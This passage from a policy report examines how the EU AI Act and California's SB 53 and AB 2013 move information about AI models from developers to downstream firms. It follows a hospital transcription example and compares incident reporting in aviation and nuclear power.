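Annex XII does not list test results, known faults or planned changes, which the transcription firm needs most. But Article 53 also requires the documentation to give downstream firms a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, which seems hard to do while hiding a serious known fault. Developers that sign the Code also promise to answer further questions from downstream firms where the answers are needed for this understanding, normally within 14 days. A firm that gets no answer can complain to the AI Office.

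But firms mostly have to ask for this information, which works for a firm that already suspects a problem with negations. Developers must keep the documentation up to date, but Article 53 does not require them to alert customers when it changes. For models that could pose "systemic risks", Annex XI also requires the results of evaluations and a description of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. These also go in the authorities' file, so the AI Office can see the most informative tests, but the transcription firm can't insist on seeing them. Nor does Article 53 require a firm that finds a fault in the base model to tell the developer.

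Large developers voluntarily publish release notes and retirement dates, and many sell fixed versions of their models, so a careful transcription firm can avoid being surprised by some changes. Its customers still depend on it to read the notes, understand which changes matter to a hospital and tell them about those changes.

### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

Because the transcription firm fine-tunes the model, it may have to meet Article 53 itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025), a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it would document the data and training it added but not the developer's.

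Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

- **Original training:** 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- **Threshold:** a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴.
- **Fine-tuning:** 300,000 clinical notes of about 500 words each come to roughly 200 million tokens, so one pass takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁸) = 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

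The firm would need 25,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. It therefore stays an ordinary customer under Article 53, and the records company gets no Annex XII documents about the version it buys.

The firm may not know how much computation the original model took, because that figure on the form goes to the authorities and not to customers. If the firm can't estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold. The threshold is 10²³ for an ordinary general-purpose model, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10²², and 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The transcription firm's computation would still be about 400 times below 3.3 × 10²².

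A computing threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms paperwork. But it measures the amount of computation used, not the effect on the model's behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can undo a fairness property of the base model. A modest amount of training on notes from one unusual hospital could plausibly cause the tool to misread a symbol for "no".

### What suppliers must tell the makers of high-risk systems

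Article 25 fills some of these gaps, but only for high-risk systems and only once the rules for those systems apply. It first sets out who counts as the provider. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital that started using a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first could become a provider.

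Article 25(2) then requires the original provider to help the new one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk rules, made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must now hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give targeted access for testing. This is close to what the transcription firm would want from the model developer. However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

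Article 25(4) covers ordinary suppliers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of components. But the amendment did not add a list of contents for the agreement like the one in Article 25(2), so whether a supplier must mention failure modes depends on what the provider needs and how well it negotiates.

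A larger problem, according to Schnurr, is that Article 25(4) mentions only the supplier and the provider of the finished system. Read literally, it would require the records company to sign an agreement with every supplier in the chain, including companies that it can't identify and that don't know their product is in a hospital. Each firm could instead make an agreement with its direct supplier, but the article barely addresses agreements further up the chain. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) reports that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on these responsibilities in June 2026.

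### The hospital example under these rules

Suppose the records company sells the transcription tool under its own name. If the tool is high-risk, that would make the company its provider. The table shows who must pass on each piece of information under the AI Act.

| Information | Now | From August 2028, if the tool is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's purpose, formats and broad data sources | Developer tells transcription firm | The same, and contracts may carry it to the records company |
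| The model sometimes drops negations | Developer should explain it as a limitation | Contracts should cover it, and the records company must warn the hospital of known risks |
| The developer updated the model over the weekend | No duty to alert anyone | Depends on the contracts |
| The ward keeps finding wrong summaries | No duty to tell a supplier | Hospital tells the records company. Further up, it depends on the contracts |
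| Another company's product has the same fault | **Reaches nobody** | **Reaches nobody, unless a contract says so** |
| The developer bought the same patient records from a broker | **Reaches nobody** | **Probably reaches nobody** |

Annex XII requires only a general description of the data's type and origin, so it doesn't cover the broker's records. "Licensed medical text" would probably satisfy it, but the transcription firm could not tell from that description that its test patients were already in the training data.

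High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs it controls. But Schnurr notes that a provider that uses a model over the internet typically has no access to the supplier's logs. After the warfarin error, the records company could show what it sent and what came back, but might not be able to show which version of the model produced the answer.

Even the right-hand column of the table is uncertain. The *Digital Omnibus* instructs the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will limit certain requirements, including those of Article 25, for products already covered by equally protective safety laws. Medical devices are among the candidates. If the device rules give the same protection, the hospital loses nothing, but those rules would then have to require a model developer that has never sold a medical device to provide information.

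### Objections

**Trade secrets.** A developer's test results can reveal where its product is weaker than a rival's, and details of its training data may be valuable. The AI Act's recitals say that sharing information along the chain should not compromise trade secrets. But this concern is much stronger for some items than for others. Disclosing that version 4 drops negations more often than version 3, or the date of an update, gives away no code or model weights (the numbers that training produces). If a developer refuses to share even these facts, it is more likely trying to protect sales than trade secrets.

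A list of ways to make a model misbehave is useful to an attacker, and a notice sent to hundreds of companies will leak. Firms therefore have good reason to delay some details until a patch exists, or to share them with fewer people. But security is a poor reason to keep quiet about accidental faults, such as the transcription tool dropping a "not", because they happen without anyone attacking the model.

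A small supplier could spend much of its time answering questionnaires from every customer, and Schnurr warns that many broad requests would delay the legitimate ones. Some companies might refuse to supply makers of high-risk systems, including medical ones. Standard templates would reduce this work, and so would publishing the general information once for everyone. The *Digital Omnibus* also lets smaller firms use a simplified form for their own technical documentation.

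Small firms also have the most to gain from a legal duty to disclose. A large bank can demand test results before it signs a contract, while a transcription firm with twelve employees gets the standard terms, which only the law can improve.

**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. They often have no contract with the people who use the model and don't know who they are. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from both sets of documentation, provided that the weights and basic information about the model are public and the model doesn't pose systemic risks. Article 25(4), by contrast, exempts open-source tools and components but not general-purpose models, so on paper it requires a written agreement with a developer who may not know the customer exists.

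For these models, a law probably can't require more than a public notice on the download page. Developers can't recall the copies, and they learn of failures only if users volunteer reports. But a firm that runs its own copy can test it as much as it likes and decide when to change versions. If the transcription firm had run its own copy, the weekend update that broke the hospital's summaries could not have taken effect unless someone at the firm had installed it.

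### Proposed remedies

Schnurr's main proposal is to pass information along the existing chain of contracts. Each company would deal with its direct supplier, which would get what it needs from its own supplier. Agreements would set out what each side must provide and what happens if either can't or won't. General information would be public, more sensitive material would go to the customer under confidentiality terms, and the most sensitive would go to a regulator or a trusted third party that checks it and vouches for it. He asks the AI Office for templates, worked examples and clear limits on what a customer may demand. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator instead of the customer.

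This is more workable than asking the records company to negotiate with a dozen firms it doesn't know. But it adds handovers, where Hopkins and colleagues found that explanations lose accuracy, so the templates should require firms to forward the original notices.

A more questionable proposal is that Article 25(4) should bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had such a contract and had knowingly accepted the use. In the hospital example, the transcription firm would have duties under this article but the model developer would have none, even though the developer's update caused the fault. The developer would help only if its contract with the transcription firm, which is likely to be the standard one, required it to. Schnurr recognises that bargaining power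 is unequal and that cooperation may fail just after an incident, and wants further guidance on the upstream links and on such failures. Without that guidance, the narrower scope would leave the hospital about where it is now. CERRE's members, who include Microsoft and Apple, supported or contributed to the project. According to the paper, its views are the author's own, but large suppliers would benefit from this recommendation.

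In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) raise the opposite worry, that firms which modify a model can add dangerous capabilities or weaken its safeguards. Rules that bind only the original developer would miss this risk. They compare direct duties on the modifying firms, duties on the original developer to limit what others can do to its model, and softer tools such as voluntary guidance or clearer liability law. They expect that duties on the original developer will be necessary because the modifying firms are so numerous and varied. They would consider regulating the modifying firms directly where those firms could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

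That approach suits a developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers, because the developer can see the training data, refuse some changes and test the result. It would also give the developer a reason to collect the information from downstream firms that Article 53 leaves out. It works much less well for open weights. It was also designed for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a developer could comply fully and still never learn of an error such as a missing "not" in a patient's file.

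## Whether published information gets used

A hospital that receives no documents from a model's developer can still read whatever the developer publishes. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information about catastrophic risk, and California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act require summaries of training data. Large developers now publish under all three laws. It is much less clear whether anyone has changed a decision after reading what they publish. Most of the evidence on whether disclosure changes decisions comes from older rules about food and restaurants.

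### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, and protects its model weights against theft, among other things. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which can form part of the "system card" that most large developers already issue. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they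 removed and why.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. For each, it describes tiers of capability and matching precautions. It covers the law's list of subjects well, but this was fairly easy to do because SB 53 leaves the approach to the developer. A reader can confirm that Anthropic has a threshold for biological weapons, but judging whether the threshold is in the right place takes expertise and probably the raw test results.

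The hospital would find the intended uses and restrictions helpful. It would learn nothing about dropped negations from the required risk summaries, because those cover catastrophic risks, and SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

### Summaries of training data

AB 2013, unlike SB 53, applies to developers of every size. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* requires the developer to post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve items, including the sources or owners of the data, the rough number of data points, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed any, and whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information.

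The EU's public summary of training data follows a fixed form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists who the summary should help, including copyright holders, people whose personal data a developer collected, researchers, and firms that want to judge whether a model's data is diverse enough for their product. The duty to publish a summary also covers open-source models.

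OpenAI has published training data summaries under both laws, and comparing them shows what difference a template makes. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words, while its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All OpenAI's systems | GPT-6 Astra and its later releases |
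| Sources | Public, partner, user, trainer and synthetic data | The same kinds, plus two names: the public web archive Common Crawl and OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, over 1 billion images, over 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Models that generated synthetic data | No names | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed specialised models |
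| Websites | No names | Kinds of website, no names |

The Commission's template clearly drew out more facts. For websites, which matter most to copyright holders, it asks for a list of the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, in the format "example.com". But OpenAI wrote that the main ones include "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", government resources, document-sharing services and community sites. A newspaper can't tell from this whether OpenAI crawled it. OpenAI can argue that its answer is enough because the Commission's notice also describes this item as a summary "in summarised narrative form", but the template's instruction is hard to read that way.

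The two summaries also give different dates. OpenAI says in the California summary that it started collecting data in about 2018, but in the EU summary it dates its crawled data from March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. Both could be true if OpenAI obtained older crawls from somebody else, but it doesn't explain the difference in either document.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for the training-content summaries that the EU requires. In January 2026, five months after the duty began, they found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft may not have intended as an EU summary. They scored all five on up to 242 points, such as whether the developer had filled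 in a field and whether a reader could understand the answer. Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Microsoft scored 33% and 25%. In answer to a question about whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, and a false answer could score as highly as a true one. Still, Apertus shows that a small developer can complete the form properly, so cost is a weak excuse for large developers that don't.

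The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained the power to fine developers. The summary was due when OpenAI released the model in December 2025. The GPT-6 Astra summary, by contrast, is dated the day before that model's European release. The prospect of a fine seems to have led OpenAI to publish when the duty alone had not.

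Short disclosures may also become the norm in California. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that many developers had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would post, and it expected those developers to follow the two companies' examples. Anthropic's summary is the more detailed of the two.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, whether or not a law requires it. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company's flagship model one point for each of 100 indicators that the company's disclosures satisfy. "Upstream" indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model. Others cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and "downstream" indicators cover its distribution, usage policies and effects on society. Companies see their scores before publication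 and can contest them or disclose more.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Range | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | The researchers searched public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14–95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled six |

The average scores are hard to compare across years because the index changed. Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new procedure, which prompted companies to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then rewrote many indicators and added companies. Without the four companies that the 2024 edition had not scored (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), the 2025 average rises to about 49. The choice of companies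 could therefore explain nearly half of the apparent fall, and the rewritten indicators could explain some of the rest.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which is probably too much for new questions alone to explain.

Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Companies usually publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of them adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. This overlap could mislead the transcription firm if the developer had bought the same patient records from a broker.

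The Index is also a small test of whether publicity changes conduct. At its launch, Rishi Bommasani, one of its creators, hoped the ranking would motivate companies to improve (quoted in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). It clearly had some effect in 2024, when companies set up internal procedures to produce their reports. By 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

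### The three disclosure fallacies

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that laws on training data go wrong in three ways, which they call fallacies.

The "specification gap" is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies publish. An illustrator who wants to know whether her drawings were used to train a model can learn from OpenAI's California summary only that the data "may" include copyrighted work. She needs to be able to submit a drawing and get a yes or no, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. They found no current policy that requires it. A description of the data may also be of little use to someone worried about biased outputs, because a developer can correct for skewed data during training or introduce a bias that the data didn't contain.

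Membership access has its own technical problems. A plain text search misses paraphrases and translations, and language models can reproduce a passage that was never in their training data by joining fragments of others. OpenAI told California legislators in December 2025 that they shouldn't make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency*, 2025). Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that developers could not list every copyrighted work they use, because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against. That is a good objection to requiring a complete list, but a weaker one to requiring developers to answer a question about one work. The Commission already recommends, but doesn't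 require, that developers answer such questions about particular websites.

The "enforcement gap" is widest in California. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and provides for no audits. Shen and colleagues expect the Attorney General to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and could then win only an injunction or restitution. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

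An honest summary can also expose a developer to a copyright lawsuit worth far more than $2,500, so a developer that thinks only about money may prefer to break the disclosure law. xAI sued to block the law, AB 2013, in December 2025, arguing that it would destroy xAI's trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The court heard oral argument in xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

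Shen and colleagues think that nutrition labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often take as their model, weaken the advocates' case. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers have no federal right to sue, so competitors do much of the policing.

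Training-data summaries are even harder to check. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but nobody can tell from a model's answers alone whether the developer licensed its data. The AI Office can check whether a developer completed the template correctly, but it will not check work by work whether particular content was used to train a model.

The "impact gap" remains even if the information is relevant and true. Readers may not understand it, or may have no better alternative, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. Shen and colleagues give the example of sesame. After the US made it a labelled allergen, more food products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to be penalised for listing too much than too little. Google's statement that its datasets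 "may include" copyrighted material looks like the same tactic, since it would be true of almost any large model and readers learn nothing from it about Google's own data.

Shen and colleagues make a strong case against AB 2013. They are less convincing on nutrition labels, because their figures mostly measure whether the labels are accurate, rather than how they affect the food. In 2019 Siyi Shangguan, Dariush Mozaffarian and colleagues pooled dozens of labelling studies and estimated that labels led manufacturers to cut artificial trans fat by about 64% and sodium by about 9%. Manufacturers can apparently be embarrassed into changing a recipe even when labels are badly policed, if the label includes a number that shoppers and journalists can compare.

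### Targeted transparency and the restaurant grades

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil developed the more hopeful theory in *Full Disclosure* (2007) after studying 18 disclosure policies, many of which they found ineffective or even counterproductive. "Targeted transparency", as they call it, works through a cycle. People receive a fact when they are making a decision, in a form that fits how they already decide. Some choose differently, and the company notices and changes its conduct in the way the legislature wanted. The policy fails if any of these steps fails.

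Restaurant hygiene grades became the standard example of published information that people use. From 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County had to display in the window the grade from their latest inspection (A, B or C), where customers see it just before deciding whether to go in. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that customers had become more sensitive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%.

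The health result has not held up. In 2019 Daniel Ho, who also co-wrote the three-fallacies paper, re-examined it with Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, using more hospital data and records of reported illnesses. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the grades came in. Illness then fell as the outbreak passed, and it also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

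Ho had already found other problems in 2012, in a study of over 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a good score barely predicted how clean a restaurant would be at later inspections. The city was also diverting inspectors to settle disputes over grades, which took them away from more serious hazards.

There is some evidence that grades changed how restaurants performed at inspections, but no good evidence that they prevented illness. This is discouraging for AI, because few disclosures could be simpler or better timed than a letter on a restaurant door. An official had also inspected the kitchen before the grade was posted, whereas nobody inspects the datasets before OpenAI publishes a summary.

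### Who would act on the information in AI

California's Attorney General told the appeals court that AB 2013 gives people facts that "will help consumers decide" whether to use one model or another, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). This seems optimistic, because a person choosing a chatbot would have to look for the summary on a help page, and would then find that several companies had made much the same general statements. The argument also leaves out hospital patients, who don't choose the model used in their care.

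Business buyers are more promising users of published information. The hospital's purchasing department, the records company and the transcription firm each make a deliberate choice, can often pick another supplier, and employ people who can read a technical document. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers some support for this. In 2025, companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many upstream points as the others. This may be because their customers ask for the information, but there are only four such companies and they may differ in other ways. Buyers can use only information they can compare, and safety frameworks are hard to compare when each developer writes in its own terms.

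Copyright holders have the strongest reason to act on published information, and they can go to court. A newspaper that found its domain name in a developer's summary of training data could ask for a licence or sue. This gives the developer a strong reason not to name the newspaper, so voluntary disclosure is least likely where it would have the most effect. For copyright holders, the law therefore has to specify exactly what developers must disclose, and an authority has to reject answers that leave it out.

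Most people will rely on others to read the documents. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules for journalists, researchers and non-profits, who can turn the disclosures into something usable. Blankvoort and colleagues did this for the EU summaries, but first had to search legal pages and model repositories for them. A single public register would have made that search unnecessary.

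SB 53's safety frameworks can be enforced even if few people read them, because one official in the Attorney General's office who notices a broken promise can start a case. But the official has to know what the company did to notice, and the company writes both the framework and the transparency report. Orr (2026) makes a related complaint in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, that summaries of a training dataset's contents leave out the practices and reasoning behind it.

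The most useful information for the hospital would be how often each transcription tool drops a negation, measured independently by the same method for every product and published before the hospital signs a contract. None of the three laws requires anyone to publish that number.

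## Incident reporting in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have collected reports of their failures for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares the reporting systems of nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each system by seven design choices, all of which involve trade-offs.

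| Design choice | Options | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding somebody responsible | Fines punish carelessness but discourage honest reports |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users or victims; a regulator or a neutral body | More reporters give a fuller picture and more duplicates. A regulator can act on a report, but people trust a neutral body more |
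| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Everyone benefits from hearing about a safety hazard, but details of a security flaw also help attackers |
| How far things have gone | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | A low threshold brings earlier warnings and more noise |
| Compulsion | Voluntary or mandatory | A mandate brings in the worst events. Volunteers also report small ones, but only if they trust the system |
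| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Hiding names protects reporters but makes it harder to follow up |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Wider sharing spreads the lesson but gives companies more to fear from reporting |

The goal of a reporting system constrains most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found few systems used for both learning and punishment, because a mechanic is unlikely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine him for it. They suggest that an industry with both goals may need more than one system. They also stress near misses, which are far more common than accidents. One estimate they cite is up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

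Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-developed reporting and did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. Their comparison is therefore a good guide to how such systems work, but a legislature can't use it to determine whether those systems prevent accidents.

### How a pilot's report travels

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

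The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme the next year. Since April 1976 the space agency NASA has run the system that receives the reports, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) set out the procedure. Suppose a pilot climbs past the altitude that a controller gave her:

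1. She describes the event on a form. To qualify for protection from penalties, she must send it within ten days of the violation, or of the day she knew or should have known about it.
2. Two NASA analysts read the report within five working days. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they group together any reports of the same event.
3. If the report points to a hazard that somebody could fix, NASA sends an alert without names to the organisation in charge, such as the FAA or an airport.
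4. If the report deserves full analysis, an analyst may phone the pilot for more detail and then codes the event by type and cause.
5. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries her name and address, which is her proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify her or others in the report.
6. The anonymous version of a fully analysed report goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

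Accidents and crimes are outside the system. If a report describes one, NASA passes it on to the authorities with the names still attached.

The protection from penalties is also narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report or use it against the pilot, but if it learns about the altitude error another way, such as from radar, it can still record that she broke a rule. It will waive the fine or licence suspension only if the error was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she lacks the competence to fly. She must also have had no other violation on record in the previous five years.

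NASA receives the reports because pilots have little reason to admit mistakes to the FAA, which can revoke their licences. The FAA concluded that people would report more if a third party guaranteed their anonymity, and it said in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's anonymity. Another reason, according to Wei and Heim, is that regulators may prefer not to receive reports that make them look bad.

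It is less clear which feature makes people report. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun asked whether immunity was the vital one. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railway staff, modelled on the aviation one, and its record suggests that a neutral recipient isn't enough. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, according to figures cited by Wei and Heim. Some of those later left because they thought it didn't work.

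In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total since 1976 at over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. Researchers can search the public database, and NASA publishes a monthly newsletter with excerpts from the reports.

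A 2023 alert about Los Angeles airport shows how such reports can lead to change. Pilots had trouble with the taxiway markings, signs and charts in one area. The airport replied that the area met the official standards, but that it would enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the pavement for an active taxiway. An auditor who compared the markings with the standards would have passed them, but somebody who had tried to use them in bad weather noticed the problem.

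NASA cannot order anyone to fix a reported hazard. It also does not verify the reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, so an entry in the database is one person's account of what happened.

### Investigators who cannot punish

When an aircraft has an accident rather than a near miss, a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates the causes and recommends changes. It can demand records and take possession of wreckage, but it can't fine an airline, ground an aircraft or rewrite a rule. The FAA must respond to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days but can reject them.

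The NTSB invites the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA to send technical staff to help establish the facts. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. Wei and Heim think that early access to the information makes companies more willing to cooperate. The NTSB's own staff then write the analysis, and its board votes on the "probable cause".

US federal law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB applies this bar to its own conclusions but not to its investigators' factual reports. Relatives of the dead can therefore use the flight data and the measurements from the wreckage, and hire their own experts to argue about the cause. Investigators may testify about what they found but may not give an opinion on who was to blame.

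This is one answer to the dispute over the engineer's memo in the hospital example. The public gets a frank account of the cause, and the injured patient keeps her access to the facts. But the law that protects what the board writes generally doesn't protect the company's own documents, so the engineer would still have a reason to put nothing in writing.

### Nuclear power: deadlines in hours

Nuclear regulators rely much less on volunteers and anonymity. The company that operates an American reactor must report listed events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which staffs an operations centre around the clock. The deadline depends on the event:

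| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency |
| 4 hours | The protection system shuts down a running reactor, or the licence conditions force the operator to begin a shutdown |
| 8 hours | Serious damage to a safety barrier, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working |
| 60 days | A written report on the event, its causes and the repairs |

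The NRC counts the 60 days from the operator's discovery of the event. It publishes the early notifications on its website, often within a day or so, and they name the plant. The later written reports are also public. In recent years, operators of the country's roughly 95 reactors have filed at most a few hundred written reports a year, far fewer than pilots file.

The nuclear reporting duty has all five parts that make a transparency duty enforceable, including a way to check compliance, which Illinois's incident-reporting duty mostly lacks. The NRC stations its own inspectors at the plants, so an operator that hides an event runs a real risk of being caught. The NRC can also fine the operator or shut the reactor down.

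The industry has long complained that some of these notifications are pointless. In August 2018 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC to abolish all the non-emergency ones. NRC staff proposed to drop only those that are unimportant to safety, that need no prompt action from the agency or that it can track in other ways. They concluded that six kinds of notification could be dropped, and NRC slides gave February 2026 as the date for sending a final rule to the commissioners. The dispute suggests that AI lawmakers could test any reporting deadline by asking what the recipient would do with the report on the first day. A state can evacuate a town within hours of a call from a reactor, but an emergency management agency that hears about a misbehaving AI model may have nobody who knows how to respond.

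### Peer review after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 was also preceded by a near miss. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and somebody noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The customers had not received these instructions when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

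As in the example of the forty hospitals, only the supplier could see the pattern, and it did not share the warning outside the company.

The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from rival companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant and grades it. INPO reports the grades to the companies' chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO also shares lessons from events at one plant with all the others. The public doesn't see the reviews. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a second serious accident at any plant could have ruined the industry.

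Rees also wrote that peer pressure alone sometimes achieved little. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company did not do enough in response. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the company's board, and the company's top executives left.

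Peer reviewers also miss problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it. The operating company later agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid.

The White House Accord also relies on companies to hold one another to shared standards, but it has no equivalent of the mutual insurer that acts on INPO's grades or the regulator that can close a nuclear plant.

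### Did reporting make flying safer?

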